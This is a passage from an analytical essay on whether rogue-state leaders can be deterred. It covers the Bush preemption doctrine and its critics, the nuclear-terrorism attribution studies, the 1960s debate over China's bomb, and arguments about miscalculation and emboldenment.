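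The White House said it would not use force in every case, would aim to eliminate a specific threat, and would work with allies on a common assessment of the most dangerous threats. It also warned other nations not to use preemption as a pretext for aggression. Steinberg and colleagues objected that the White House had not distinguished between destroying dangerous weapons and overthrowing dangerous governments.

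### "Less likely to work"

The chapter's main claim about deterrence is that deterrence "based only upon the threat of retaliation" is "less likely to work" against the leaders of rogue states than it was against the Soviet Union. The word "only" leaves room for deterrence by other means. Elsewhere the White House wrote that if the United States could limit the effects of a WMD attack on its people, this would "help deter those who possess such weapons". This is deterrence by denial, which assumes that the opponent cares whether his attack succeeds.

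A few lines before the comparison, however, the White House cited "the inability to deter a potential attacker" as one reason the United States could no longer wait to be attacked. That phrase is not qualified by "less likely", and it comes in a passage about the goals of both rogue states and terrorists. The White House applied the flat statement that deterrence "will not work" only to terrorists, but a reader who treats the two kinds of enemy as one can easily think it applied to both.

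The case for preventive war does not need the stronger claim. Let *r* be the chance that deterrence eventually fails against a ruler with nuclear weapons, *D* the damage if it does, and *K* the cost of a war that would stop him from getting them. War looks better than waiting if

*r*·*D* > *K*.

If a nuclear attack would do a hundred times as much damage as the war, the expected damage from relying on deterrence is greater than that from the war once the chance of failure exceeds 1 percent. A 2 percent chance of failure each year adds up to about a one in three chance of at least one failure in twenty years. Someone can therefore believe that a ruler will probably respond to threats and still favour attacking him first. The White House made the same point when it wrote that the greater the threat, "the greater is the risk of inaction".

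This is the best version of the argument, but it depends on numbers that nobody knows. A government must guess *r* from a ruler's past behaviour, and it may badly underestimate *K*. The inequality also assumes that the war would remove the danger and that the ruler would get the weapon if left alone. If *D* is large enough, almost any hostile nuclear power satisfies the inequality, as Stalin's Soviet Union would have in the late 1940s. The White House dated Soviet caution mainly from the Cuban missile crisis, which implied that Soviet leaders had been less cautious before it, but deterrence had held in those years too.

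### The speeches

Officials were often blunter in their speeches than in the strategy. Bush gave the best-known speech to graduating army cadets on 1 June 2002, presenting the doctrine in the White House's *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy in West Point* (2002). He first said that deterrence and containment still applied "in some cases". But he said deterrence meant nothing against terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend, and containment was "not possible" when "unbalanced dictators" could put WMD on missiles or secretly give them to terrorists. Air & Space Forces Magazine later summarised him as saying that neither would work against such dictators, but he had ruled out deterrence only for terrorists. The word "unbalanced" went beyond the September strategy, in which the White House accused these leaders of taking risks but not of being mentally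 disordered.

On 26 August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney told a veterans' organisation in Nashville that "old doctrines of security do not apply" (White House, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention*, 2002). Bush had said in June that dictators could pass weapons to terrorists, but Cheney went further and spoke of dictators who "are prepared to share them". He said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had WMD and was amassing them to use against the United States and its friends. If Saddam also had nuclear weapons, Cheney said, he could be expected to seek control of the whole Middle East and blackmail other countries.

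Cheney also answered people who wanted to wait until Saddam had a nuclear weapon. He predicted that many of them would then say the United States could not act because he had one. This is a serious point, since a preventive attack becomes much more dangerous once the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons. But it also shows that Cheney feared a bomb would keep the United States from attacking Iraq, which would give Saddam a great deal of protection even if he never used it.

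On 7 October, a few days before Congress voted on authorising war, Bush (2002) said in *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio* that Iraq could decide "on any given day" to give a chemical or biological weapon to terrorists, and so attack the United States "without leaving any fingerprints". He warned that if Americans waited for a "smoking gun", it might turn out to be "a mushroom cloud". He said Iraq could have a nuclear weapon in less than a year if it obtained a piece of highly enriched uranium a little larger than a softball.

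Yet Bush was also using threats to influence Iraqi decisions. He tried to compel Saddam by telling him that full compliance with UN demands was his only choice, though he said he had little reason to expect Saddam to comply. He warned that a regime "faced with its own demise" might attempt desperate measures, and he tried to deter Iraqi generals from carrying them out by advising them to refuse such orders or face punishment as war criminals. His remark about desperate measures suggests that Saddam would be more dangerous once he had nothing left to lose, and so that the hope of survival was still restraining him.

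American-led teams searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. Their findings discredited the factual claims in these speeches, but do not show how a ruler who had such weapons would respond to threats.

### What September 11 changed

Before the attacks, some of the same people had trusted deterrence. In early 2000 Condoleezza Rice, who was advising Bush's presidential campaign, wrote in Foreign Affairs that rogue regimes were "living on borrowed time" and that there was no need for panic. She wrote that any WMD they acquired would be "unusable" because trying to use them would bring "national obliteration". By 2002 she was Bush's national security adviser, and Steinberg and colleagues quoted the passage against the administration's new policy.

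The September 11 attacks convinced American officials that a weak enemy could do more harm, and with less warning, than they had thought, though the attacks provided no evidence about how Saddam Hussein or Kim Jong-il weighed threats. At West Point, Bush said the attacks had required a few dozen men and a few hundred thousand dollars, much less than the cost of a single tank. In Cincinnati, he said the United States had had only hints of al-Qaeda's plans beforehand.

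The record on Iraq gave those who doubted deterrence another reason to distrust reassuring estimates. Cheney recalled that before the 1991 Gulf War, when he was secretary of defense, intelligence analysts had told him that Saddam was at least five and perhaps ten years from a nuclear weapon. After the war the United States learned that Saddam might have been within a year of one. In 1995 UN inspectors were close to declaring that they had accounted for Iraq's chemical weapons and longer-range missile programmes. Then Saddam's son-in-law defected, and within days the inspectors found boxes hidden on a chicken farm that contained documents about secret weapons work.

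These surprises shifted the burden of proof for Bush and Cheney. In 2000, anyone proposing a preventive war would have had to show that deterrence was likely to fail. By October 2002, Bush was asking those who preferred to wait to show that it would hold. He said that Americans had "every reason to assume the worst" and that he was not willing to "stake one American life on trusting Saddam Hussein". Deterrence requires confidence that an opponent will look after his own interests, even if his word can't be trusted, and Bush no longer wanted to depend on that.

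The reasoning about intelligence is sound. A government that has missed one nuclear programme and one devastating plot should be less confident that it would notice the next. Bush's other inference was weaker. Explaining why Americans had to confront Iraq after living with the problem for eleven years, he said that people who hated America had been willing to crash aircraft into buildings, and that "our enemies" would be eager to use WMD. But Saddam's hatred of the United States did not show that he was as willing to die as the hijackers, and he had spent decades protecting himself from assassins and rivals.

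Bush tried to connect Iraq directly to al-Qaeda by describing high-level contacts between them and saying that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use poisons and gases. In 2004 the official commission that investigated the September 11 attacks reported that it had found no evidence of a collaborative operational relationship between the two.

Condoleezza Rice suggested a stricter test a week before the Cincinnati speech. According to Steinberg and colleagues, she said that a government should exhaust other remedies first and that "the risks of waiting must far outweigh the risks of action". This test puts much of the burden of justification back on those who want to attack. Cheney had already declared it met in August, saying that the risks of inaction were "far greater".

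### Interceptors, preventive attack and retaliation

The Bush administration wanted both missile defence and the option of preventive attack, even though a good shield reduces the need to strike first, because it did not expect any single method to be reliable. The White House's *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense Fact Sheet* (2003) described the leaders of hostile states as often "more risk prone" than Soviet leaders, and added that the United States had no mutual understandings or reliable lines of communication with them. This was another reason to doubt deterrence, because even a cautious leader may miscalculate if he misreads a warning. The Cold War rivals had built such channels over decades, including a direct link between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis.

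Like Cohen in 2000, the White House thought interceptors would discourage blackmail. It also hoped they would discourage hostile states from building missiles, but it did not present them as a substitute for retaliation. It planned to begin deploying them in 2004, with a system it expected to improve over time.

Interceptors also make a preventive attack less dangerous for the attacker, because air strikes are unlikely to destroy every missile and the interceptors would have to stop only the few that survived. But interceptors are useless against a weapon that is smuggled in. Bush said in Cincinnati that a chemical or biological attack might need only a small container and one person to deliver it. For anyone who took that danger seriously, the surest protection was to stop the hostile state from making the weapon.

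Officials did not always agree on how prominent preemption should be. Garamone (2002), writing for the armed forces' press service in October, quoted an official named Joseph who called preemption the third pillar of American policy on WMD. The White House's *National Strategy to Combat Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), published in December, instead listed coping with the consequences of an attack as the third pillar. It placed preemptive measures under defence, alongside interceptors and protective equipment, and justified them "because deterrence may not succeed".

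The December strategy also contained a traditional threat. The White House reserved the right to answer the use of WMD with "overwhelming force", including "all of our options", a phrase that covers nuclear weapons. Bush's spokesman Ari Fleischer called this a "reiteration" of earlier statements, according to CBS News. The White House expected an effective American response to have "a powerful deterrent effect" on other adversaries that had WMD or wanted them.

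Such a threat makes sense if rogue leaders are merely less reliably deterred than Soviet leaders were, because it is easy to make and useful even if it works only most of the time, but it would be pointless against leaders who could not be deterred at all. The White House called for "new methods of deterrence", so it had not given up on deterrence. It also wanted to identify the source of an attack quickly. Better ways of tracing a weapon would raise *q* and weaken the argument from covert delivery without requiring a war.

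### Later national security strategies

Bush kept the doctrine in his second National Security Strategy, published in March 2006. His deputy national security adviser, Crouch (2006), called it "the same broad strategy" as in 2002 in *Press Briefing on the National Security Strategy by Dr. J.D. Crouch*. According to CBS News' *Bush Reaffirms Strike-First Policy*, Stephen Hadley, by then the national security adviser, said the "clearest lesson" of September 11 was that the United States had to confront threats before they fully materialised. But the administration now stressed that it preferred to stop the spread of WMD through diplomacy.

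Observers disagreed about how much the 2006 National Security Strategy had changed. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) argued that the administration had reduced preemption to an option for cases where diplomacy failed, and noted that it had reaffirmed the role of nuclear forces in deterrence. *Pre-emptive War and US Foreign Policy*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argued instead that the new strategy "further institutionalizes" the doctrine. Susan Rice (2006), in *Statement on the 2006 National Security Strategy*, complained that the doctrine's presumed target had moved from Iraq to Iran. Meanwhile, the Department of Defense's 2006 strategy review described a move from "one size fits all" deterrence to "tailored deterrence for rogue powers", which makes sense only if the right threat can deter them.

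Barack Obama's administration left the promise of preemptive action out of its 2010 strategy and committed to exhausting other options before war whenever it could. Donald Trump's first administration brought back the term "rogue states" in 2017 for Iran and North Korea. In 2022, Joe Biden's administration proposed diplomacy with both countries, while strengthening deterrence against North Korea and keeping other means in reserve for Iran.

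The most recent strategy, the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), does not argue that some rulers cannot be deterred, and mentions neither "rogue states" nor North Korea. Trump's second administration wrote that "strength is the best deterrent" and that sufficiently deterred countries will not threaten American interests. It set a "high bar" for intervention and said it could have good relations with governments very different from its own. Yet it also praised the American strikes of June 2025, which it said had "significantly degraded Iran's nuclear program". The administration had carried out a preventive attack without presenting a general theory of how rogue leaders think.

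The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 described South Korea as capable of taking "primary responsibility" for deterring North Korea with more limited American support, according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026). CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* notes that the Pentagon saw North Korea as a threat mainly to South Korea and Japan, and was itself most concerned about missiles that could reach the United States. The Pentagon was more worried about Iran's intentions. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon* reports the Pentagon's assessment that Iran meant to rebuild its conventional forces and that its leaders had left open the possibility of seeking a nuclear weapon. The war with Iran began the following month, and statements about the religious beliefs of Iran's clerics revived the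 old doubt about deterrence.

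## The case that rogue leaders want to survive and can be deterred

Critics of the Bush doctrine mostly agreed that men like Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il were cruel, dishonest and hostile to the United States, but denied that they would knowingly bring about their own destruction. In November 2002, four months before the invasion of Iraq, the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt (2002) argued in *Can Saddam Be Contained?* that containing a nuclear-armed Iraq would not require Saddam to be wise or decent. "It only takes a leader who wants to remain alive," they wrote, and to keep power.

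### Survivors with something to lose

The prominent international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued from 1981 onward that nuclear weapons make the states that own them more cautious, including states with radical or brutal rulers. Such rulers have usually risen to the top of a violent political system and stayed there. By 2002 Saddam had dominated Iraq for about thirty years, Muammar Gaddafi had ruled Libya for thirty-three and Fidel Castro had ruled Cuba for forty-three. Leaders who often misjudged deadly threats would probably not have lasted that long.

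A long reign is good evidence that a ruler wants to survive, but weaker evidence that he will read a foreign threat correctly. A dictator gets constant practice at spotting plotters and buying off generals, but he faces a war with a great power only once or twice in his life, against people he may never have met. Luck also matters, because if many dictators gamble, a few will win several times in a row and look prudent.

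The other half of the argument is that a rogue state has assets an enemy can threaten to destroy, while a terrorist network has very few. Jeffrey Record, a former staff member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, made this point in 2004 in *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation*. He added that no rogue state had ever used WMD against an enemy capable of devastating retaliation. Saddam used gas against Iranians and Kurds, who could not retaliate in kind. That fits a ruler who considers whether his victims can retaliate, though Record was generalising from very few cases.

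To deter a leader, a threat also has to endanger him personally. Patrick Morgan, another political scientist, thought Saddam cared about costs that would "directly affect him, his power and his survival". In *Deterrence and the Contemporary Situation in the Middle East* (2002), Morgan therefore wanted Washington to promise that Saddam would survive if he held back. This was an awkward promise to ask of an administration that meant to remove him. Morgan compared Iraq with Japan in 1945, when some Americans objected that demanding the emperor's removal would leave Japan's leaders no reason to surrender.

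George Tenet, the director of the CIA, had given Congress a similar assessment in a letter in October 2002. According to Mearsheimer and Walt's summary, Tenet thought Saddam was unlikely to start a WMD attack on an American target unless Washington threatened the survival of his regime. The survival argument therefore supports deterring a hostile ruler if the United States is prepared to leave him in place, but it implies that deterrence is more likely to fail if the United States sets out to overthrow him.

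Castro's conduct in 1962 is the hardest case for people who infer that a leader is cautious from his long survival in power. Morgan mentions that Castro was apparently ready to risk a general nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. On 26 October Castro wrote to Khrushchev urging a nuclear strike on the United States if American forces invaded Cuba. He expected an attack within days, so he fits the exception for rulers who think they are about to lose power. But he was wrong about the invasion, and he stayed in power for more than forty years afterwards.

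### Why nuclear blackmail fails

Bush and his officials feared that a rogue state would use a bomb to extort concessions without setting it off. Mearsheimer and Walt answered that such a threat works only if the target believes it.

Suppose a ruler demands a piece of territory, threatens a nuclear attack, and the target refuses. He must either back down, which leaves him where he started, or carry out the attack. If neither the target nor any of its allies has nuclear weapons, attacking may do him little harm, so the target has good reason to give in. If the target can retaliate, or has a protector that can, attacking will probably destroy him, and he will prefer to back down. Both sides can foresee this, so the target will refuse and the ruler gains nothing by making the demand.

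The risk-neutral leader in the earlier example would carry out his threat only if he put the chance of retaliation below 40 percent. He could hardly believe the chance was that low if the target had a secure nuclear force of its own. If the target depended on an American promise to retaliate, he might wonder whether the United States would fight a nuclear war for an ally when its own cities were at risk. Mearsheimer and Walt had little need to address that doubt in 2002 because Iraq had no missile that could reach the United States. The doubt is more serious for South Korea and Japan now that North Korea has tested intercontinental missiles.

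Khrushchev's outburst to Harriman about Berlin was an attempt at blackmail in any ordinary sense of the word. Mearsheimer and Walt therefore went too far when they also claimed that the Soviet Union, which had more than 40,000 nuclear weapons at its peak, never seriously tried to blackmail the United States. The attempt failed and Western troops stayed in Berlin, which supports their argument better than the claim that the Soviets never seriously tried.

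A ruler might instead seize territory first and then threaten to use nuclear weapons to keep it. Washington worried that Saddam would invade Kuwait again and threaten a nuclear attack if American forces came to expel him. Mearsheimer and Walt replied that he would still be choosing between withdrawal and death, and would almost certainly withdraw. But they said the United States would have to make clear, as in 1991, that it did not intend to march on Baghdad, because a ruler facing overthrow might use whatever weapons he had.

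They conceded that a bomb would make the United States think "twice (or even three times)" before trying to remove Saddam, and said this was his main reason for wanting one. But a war to free Kuwait would begin in much the same way as a war to overthrow Saddam, with air strikes on Iraqi headquarters and an American army on the border. Saddam would have to believe an American promise to stop once Kuwait was free, and an American president would have to bet that he believed it. Nuclear weapons might therefore protect a conquest to some extent, even if they were useless for blackmail in peacetime.

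Morgan noticed that officials who thought Saddam could not be deterred also expected him to be very good at deterring the United States. He found this odd because the United States could do far more harm to Iraq than Iraq could do to it, and an Iraqi threat might well make Americans more determined to remove Saddam. Bush himself did not always sound worried about blackmail. *Keeping Saddam Hussein in a Box* (Mearsheimer and Walt, 2003) quoted his State of the Union address that January, in which he said that North Korea would not blackmail the United States. He said this even though his officials believed that North Korea already had nuclear weapons.

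### Passing a bomb to terrorists

A ruler who secretly gave a bomb to terrorists might hope to escape retaliation. Mearsheimer and Walt, like Steinberg and colleagues, thought Saddam was very unlikely to try this. He had spent more than twenty years and a great deal of money seeking nuclear weapons, and Osama bin Laden despised secular rulers like him. Even close allies had been reluctant to share such weapons with each other. The Soviet Union, for example, refused repeated Chinese requests for them.

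Lieber and Press argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013) that attacking through terrorists makes sense only for a ruler who fears retaliation and expects to stay anonymous, since a ruler who did not fear retaliation could attack directly. To test whether a ruler could expect anonymity, they looked at how often investigators had identified the group behind a conventional terrorist attack, because there are no data on nuclear terrorism. Their data covered more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?*

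*Article Review 25* (Leah 2013), a review of the study, notes that researchers could name the culprit in only 40 to 45 percent of all attacks. But the rate rose with the death toll, reaching 73 percent for attacks that killed a hundred people or more. It was 97 percent (36 out of 37) for attacks that killed at least ten people on the soil of the United States or a major ally.

Investigators would then have to trace the group to a government. Lieber and Press thought this would be easy because few states sponsor terrorism and most sponsored groups have only one or two patrons. A government would also want to give its bomb to a group it had trusted for years, and that relationship would point investigators to the government. They wrote in a Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, that Pakistan, for example, would never entrust its future to Hezbollah,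 which Iran sponsors. In 2013 they counted Pakistan as the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The list has since grown, because the United States again designated North Korea a sponsor of terrorism in 2017 and Iran later enriched uranium close to weapons grade.

The argument works even if these rates do not carry over exactly to a nuclear attack. The ruler in the previous section's example of a covert attack would attack only if he put the chance of punishment below one in two hundred. If investigators identified the group 97 percent of the time but traced it to its sponsor in only half of those cases, and the president retaliated in only half of the cases they traced, the chance of punishment would still be about 24 percent, nearly fifty times that threshold.

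Critics reply that attribution may be slow or uncertain. After the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in December 1988, American and Scottish prosecutors took almost three years to charge two Libyans. A grand jury took five years to indict the men accused of the 1996 bombing of American airmen's housing in Saudi Arabia. American officials believed that Iran had backed them, but the United States never retaliated by force. So even when investigators solve a case, the state responsible may go unpunished. After a nuclear explosion, a president would be under far more pressure to act, but would also want to be very sure who was responsible before destroying a country.

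A commenter on *The Sham of All Fears*, a summary by Lieber and Press (2013), asked what would happen if a government blamed a semi-independent part of its own security services, such as Pakistan's military intelligence agency. Press replied with a hypothetical in which an adviser suggests to Iran's supreme leader that they bomb Israel through Hezbollah, blame a rogue commander, and count on their enemies to be fair. He predicted that the adviser would be hanged. This is mostly a good answer, but Press admitted that it covers only deliberate transfers. If a regime collapsed, an officer might take a bomb, and the United States would have nobody left to deter. Leah adds that the material might come from an individual such as A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

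The evidence that attackers would be identified is also weaker for the biological and chemical weapons that Bush feared Iraq might pass to terrorists. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. Although the attack took place in the United States and set off an enormous investigation, the FBI spent years on the wrong suspect and named an army scientist only in 2008, after his death. The attack killed too few people to count among the 37.

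Mearsheimer and Walt argued that the United States could deter Saddam from giving away a bomb even if it might not be able to prove he had done so. He could never be sure that it would not "incinerate him anyway" on mere suspicion, and they wanted Washington to tell him so. That threat makes giving away a bomb more dangerous, but a ruler who expects to be blamed for any attack, whether or not he had a part in it, has less reason to stay out of one. The threat works best if he thinks investigators will usually identify who was responsible, which is why Lieber and Press wanted American officials to stop complaining in public about the gaps in their ability to trace nuclear material.

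### Deterring Iraq during the invasion

Jervis (2003), in *The Confrontation between Iraq and the U.S.*, accused the Bush administration of inconsistency. It justified the invasion by saying that threats could not restrain Saddam, then relied on threats to stop him from attacking the invading army with the chemical and biological weapons that officials believed he had. The invasion would take away his power and probably his life, and everyone agreed that deterrence would be weakest in that situation. On 17 March 2003, days before the invasion, Bush repeated his Cincinnati warning to Iraqi officers and added that following orders would be no defense.

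Jervis, in *Understanding the Bush Doctrine*, noted that officials who doubted deterrence were still counting on America's reputation to restrain other regimes. Bush predicted that Saddam's fall would give those regimes "a clear warning" not to support terrorism, but a warning works only on rulers who consider what might happen to them. Mearsheimer and Walt found the same tension among many opponents of the war, who agreed that Saddam could not be deterred but wanted to use the threat of invasion to make him readmit weapons inspectors. Compelling a leader to act is usually harder than deterring him, yet Saddam readmitted the inspectors in November 2002.

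The administration had a partial defence against Jervis's charge. Bush addressed his warning to officers, who could hope to outlive the regime, and American troops crossed the border with protective suits in case the warning failed. An official could also believe that Saddam would probably hold back in 2003, and still prefer that risk to relying on the same odds for decades after he had a nuclear bomb. The charge therefore does much more damage to the claim that threats meant nothing to Saddam than to the White House's more careful claim that deterrence was "less likely to work". The invasion could not show whether he would have been deterred, since Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction to use.

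### China's bomb

American officials had this argument earlier about Mao Zedong, who seemed more frightening than Saddam. In Moscow in November 1957, Mao said that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity, but that the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. His economic policies then caused a famine that killed tens of millions of Chinese. According to an adviser, President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s".

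Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified papers to show that the Kennedy White House's discussions of attacking China's nuclear plants went well beyond mere talk, which is how Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed them. William Foster, head of the government's arms control agency, recalled Kennedy musing about "an anonymous airplane" that could destroy the plants. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a list of ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. It included sabotage, a blockade, raids by the Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, conventional air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target. In his covering memorandum, General Curtis LeMay called it "unrealistic to use overt military force" and warned that China might retaliate and the war might spread.

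Kennedy's advisers thought Soviet help would reduce that danger. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963, but Khrushchev later rebuffed proposals for joint action. Officials then discussed commando raids with Taiwan. Meanwhile, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was studying what China could do with a bomb. He concluded that it would not much alter the balance of power in Asia, because American nuclear forces would remain overwhelmingly superior. He expected the United States to keep facing "relatively low-level border wars" and revolutionary movements with Chinese support. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), the study recommended no change of policy, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it well.

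The Diplomat's title gives Lyndon Johnson a little too much credit. By the time China was ready to test, Johnson was president and running for election, he wanted no confrontation, and Moscow was still refusing to help. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected plutonium and were astonished that the bomb contained enriched uranium. They had mistaken a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor and thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was too small to make material for a weapon, so an air strike in 1963 might well have hit the wrong target.

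On the day of the test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It kept its arsenal small for more than half a century, then began expanding it rapidly around 2020. Leah recounts that American officials in the 1960s considered whether Chinese agents might smuggle a bomb into the United States, and judged it unlikely because the American response would be devastating. Mao never tried it. But in 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island, despite the far larger Soviet nuclear arsenal, much as Robert Johnson had expected when he forecast low-level border wars. In the early 1980s, after Mao's death, China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design, and Khan's network later passed one of Chinese origin to Libya. China had helped another state rather than a terrorist group, but it could not control where its help ended up.

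Gavin, in *Blasts from the Past*, calls nuclear-armed China a "far more terrifying" threat than Saddam's Iraq and argues that the Bush administration had rejected the lessons of the 1960s. China's case shows that a ruler's brutality and boasts reveal little about what he will do with a bomb. When Mao spoke lightly of nuclear war, he had no nuclear weapons, and the United States had recently threatened him with its own. Claiming not to care was a sensible way for a weak state to blunt those threats. Burr and Richelson date Mao's decision to build a bomb to January 1955, during a crisis with the United States over islands near Taiwan.

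### A small sample

China is only one example. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, counts eight states that have built the bomb since the United States did, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Record acknowledges that this does not prove deterrence works, since some of these governments may never have wanted to attack anyone.

Even if every quiet year counts as a success for deterrence, few of those years involved the kind of ruler in dispute. North Korea, the only state on the usual American lists of rogues to have built a bomb, first tested one in October 2006. Even if deterrence had a 2 percent chance of failing each year, as in the earlier example, the twenty quiet years since then would be likely. Adding Stalin's three and a half years with the bomb and Mao's twelve brings the total to roughly thirty-six years, and the chance of no failure in that time would still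 be almost 50 percent.

Since 1945, the nuclear powers have together possessed nuclear weapons for around 500 years without an attack. That record makes an average failure rate of 2 percent a year very implausible. But most of those years belong to governments such as Britain's and France's, which nobody in this dispute called undeterrable, and the years are not independent trials, since a single crisis can endanger several countries at once.

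Record quotes the political scientist Richard Betts's judgement that earlier American arguments for preventive war against the Soviet Union and China "proved terribly wrong". The feared harm did not occur, but it is harder to say whether those arguments overstated the risk, because a one-in-five danger would most likely have passed without harm as well. Years without nuclear use are consistent both with a ruler who would never use a bomb and with one who has a small chance of using it every year. To tell them apart, a government needs evidence of how that ruler has behaved under threat.

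## The case that rational leaders may still miscalculate or grow bolder

In *Why Iraq Can't Be Deterred*, Kenneth Pollack (2002), who had handled Persian Gulf affairs on Clinton's National Security Council, agreed with Mearsheimer and Walt that Saddam Hussein wanted to live. But he called Saddam "unintentionally suicidal" because Saddam had a record of starting fights that could have destroyed him, without seeing how dangerous they were.

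Writers who take this middle position accept that rogue-state leaders are rational and want to survive, but doubt that this makes deterrence safe. A leader may misjudge the danger he is in. He may also take more risks once he has a nuclear weapon, because he expects it to protect him.

### Misjudging the danger

Pollack began with 1974, when Iraq attacked its Kurdish rebels, whom Iran was arming. Saddam expected Iran to do nothing, but the shah sent troops into Iraqi Kurdistan, and Saddam had to sign the Algiers accord, which gave Iran disputed territory. In 1980 he invaded Iran, believing that one strong attack would bring down its new revolutionary government, and the war lasted eight years. In 1991 he stayed in Kuwait because he had convinced himself that the American-led coalition would not attack and that his army would win if it did.

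Pollack blamed Saddam's miscalculations on his ignorance of the outside world and his staff's fear of him. The Soviet envoy Yevgeny Primakov, who went to Baghdad to persuade him to leave Kuwait, later wrote that Saddam gave priority to positive reports and that anyone who brought bad news "could pay a high price".

The risk-neutral leader in the earlier example attacks if he puts his chance of escaping punishment above 60 percent. He will therefore attack if his aides have led him to believe the chance is 70 percent, even if it is really 10. Threatening a worse punishment would do little to deter him, since he already expects to lose everything if the other side retaliates. His opponents have to change his estimate of the odds, which is harder when his aides are telling him he will probably escape punishment.

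Saddam, as Pollack describes him, was rational only in a thin sense. He chose what he preferred given what he believed, but he did little to make sure his beliefs were accurate. A careful ruler who punished bad news would expect his aides to report good news whatever happened, and would discount it. Pollack's list also has the weakness that Achen and Snidal found in other case studies, since it includes the wars Saddam started and leaves out any he considered and dropped.

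The main evidence against Pollack was that Saddam did not use chemical or biological weapons in the 1991 war. In *Are the US terrified of nuclear exchanges with Iraq?*, an Irish Times interview, Pollack acknowledged that deterrence had partly worked but thought people had overstated its success. On the eve of the war, Secretary of State James Baker gave Iraq a letter threatening the "severest consequences" if it used WMD, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or carried out terrorist attacks against the United States. Saddam burned the oil fields anyway and sent out hit squads.

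The letter attached the same threat to three very different acts. Saddam could reasonably doubt that the United States would destroy him over burning oil wells, so he may have shown good judgement in crossing the lines where the threat was least believable.

Pollack also cited secret orders for a special missile unit to fire chemical and biological warheads at Israel if Iraq suffered a nuclear attack or the coalition marched on Baghdad. UN inspectors and Iraqi defectors revealed the orders after the war. No outsider knew of them at the time, so they could not have deterred anyone, and Pollack concluded that Saddam wanted revenge. But the orders applied only if Saddam was about to lose everything, and Mearsheimer and Walt also expected deterrence to fail in that case. They rejected Pollack's phrase in *An unnecessary war*, published in Prospect, and historians including Amatzia Baram have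 since re-examined Saddam's decisions.

### What outsiders need to know

Keith Payne, a strategist and former Pentagon official, warns more generally in *The Fallacies of Cold War Deterrence and a New Direction* (2003) that assuming an opponent is rational can obscure the peculiar beliefs that determine whether a threat works on him. In *Deterrence is Not Rocket Science* (2022), he lists what a government would have to find out, including the opponent's goals and how he ranks them, his willingness to accept risk and absorb harm, how he sees the country threatening him, and even the health of key leaders.

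Payne (2026), in *Fundamental Deterrence Challenges and Tailoring*, adds that an opponent needs enough "space" in his decision-making to back down. A leader may understand a threat perfectly and still feel that honour, ideology or fear leaves him no choice. Payne's examples are the islanders of Melos in 416 BC, Hitler in the Rhineland in 1936, Japan's war minister in 1945, the Cuban leadership in 1962, Arab leaders in 1973 and Saddam in 1991.

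These examples support Payne's argument less strongly than their number suggests. The Melians refused to submit to Athens, the Japanese minister resisted surrender, and Saddam would not leave Kuwait, so in all three cases the stronger side was attempting compellence, which is harder than deterrence. Hitler could easily have backed down in 1936, but he guessed correctly that France would not fight. Castro's letter to Khrushchev and Sadat's decision to attack a stronger Israel fit the argument better.

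### A shield for small wars

The second worry, often called emboldenment, is that a leader who gets the bomb might start a conventional war, send proxies across a border or make demands, trusting that nobody will dare to hit back hard. Pollack thought Saddam would use nuclear weapons to keep the United States out while he conquered or blackmailed his neighbours. Hal Brands and David Palkki later found in captured Iraqi records that Saddam had hoped a bomb would let him fight a conventional war against Israel.

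The underlying idea is the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in the 1960s. If both sides have nuclear weapons and neither would dare to use them, a smaller war is unlikely to become nuclear, so it is safer to start one. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) describes the paradox's original setting, Cold War Europe. The Soviet Union appeared to have the stronger army, and the United States was unlikely to invite the destruction of its own cities to save France or Germany. A Soviet leader might have hoped to win a conventional war without setting off a nuclear one. The United States responded by making escalation more likely, stationing troops and short-range nuclear weapons in the path of an invasion so that any attack would involve American forces from the start.

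Kapur argues that the logic is different when the attacker is the weaker side. Suppose a weak state seizes a strip of its neighbour's land. The neighbour can fight for the strip alone, or it can use its whole army and win decisively. Let *V* be the extra benefit of the larger war, *e* the chance that it turns nuclear, and *N* the loss if it does. The larger war is worthwhile, roughly, if

*V* > *e*·*N*.

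If *N* is a hundred times *V*, a 1 percent chance of nuclear war is enough to deter the neighbour. The weak attacker therefore wants a full-scale war to seem likely to turn nuclear, but a fight over the strip to have almost no chance of doing so. If fighting could not turn nuclear at any scale, the neighbour's stronger army could crush him.

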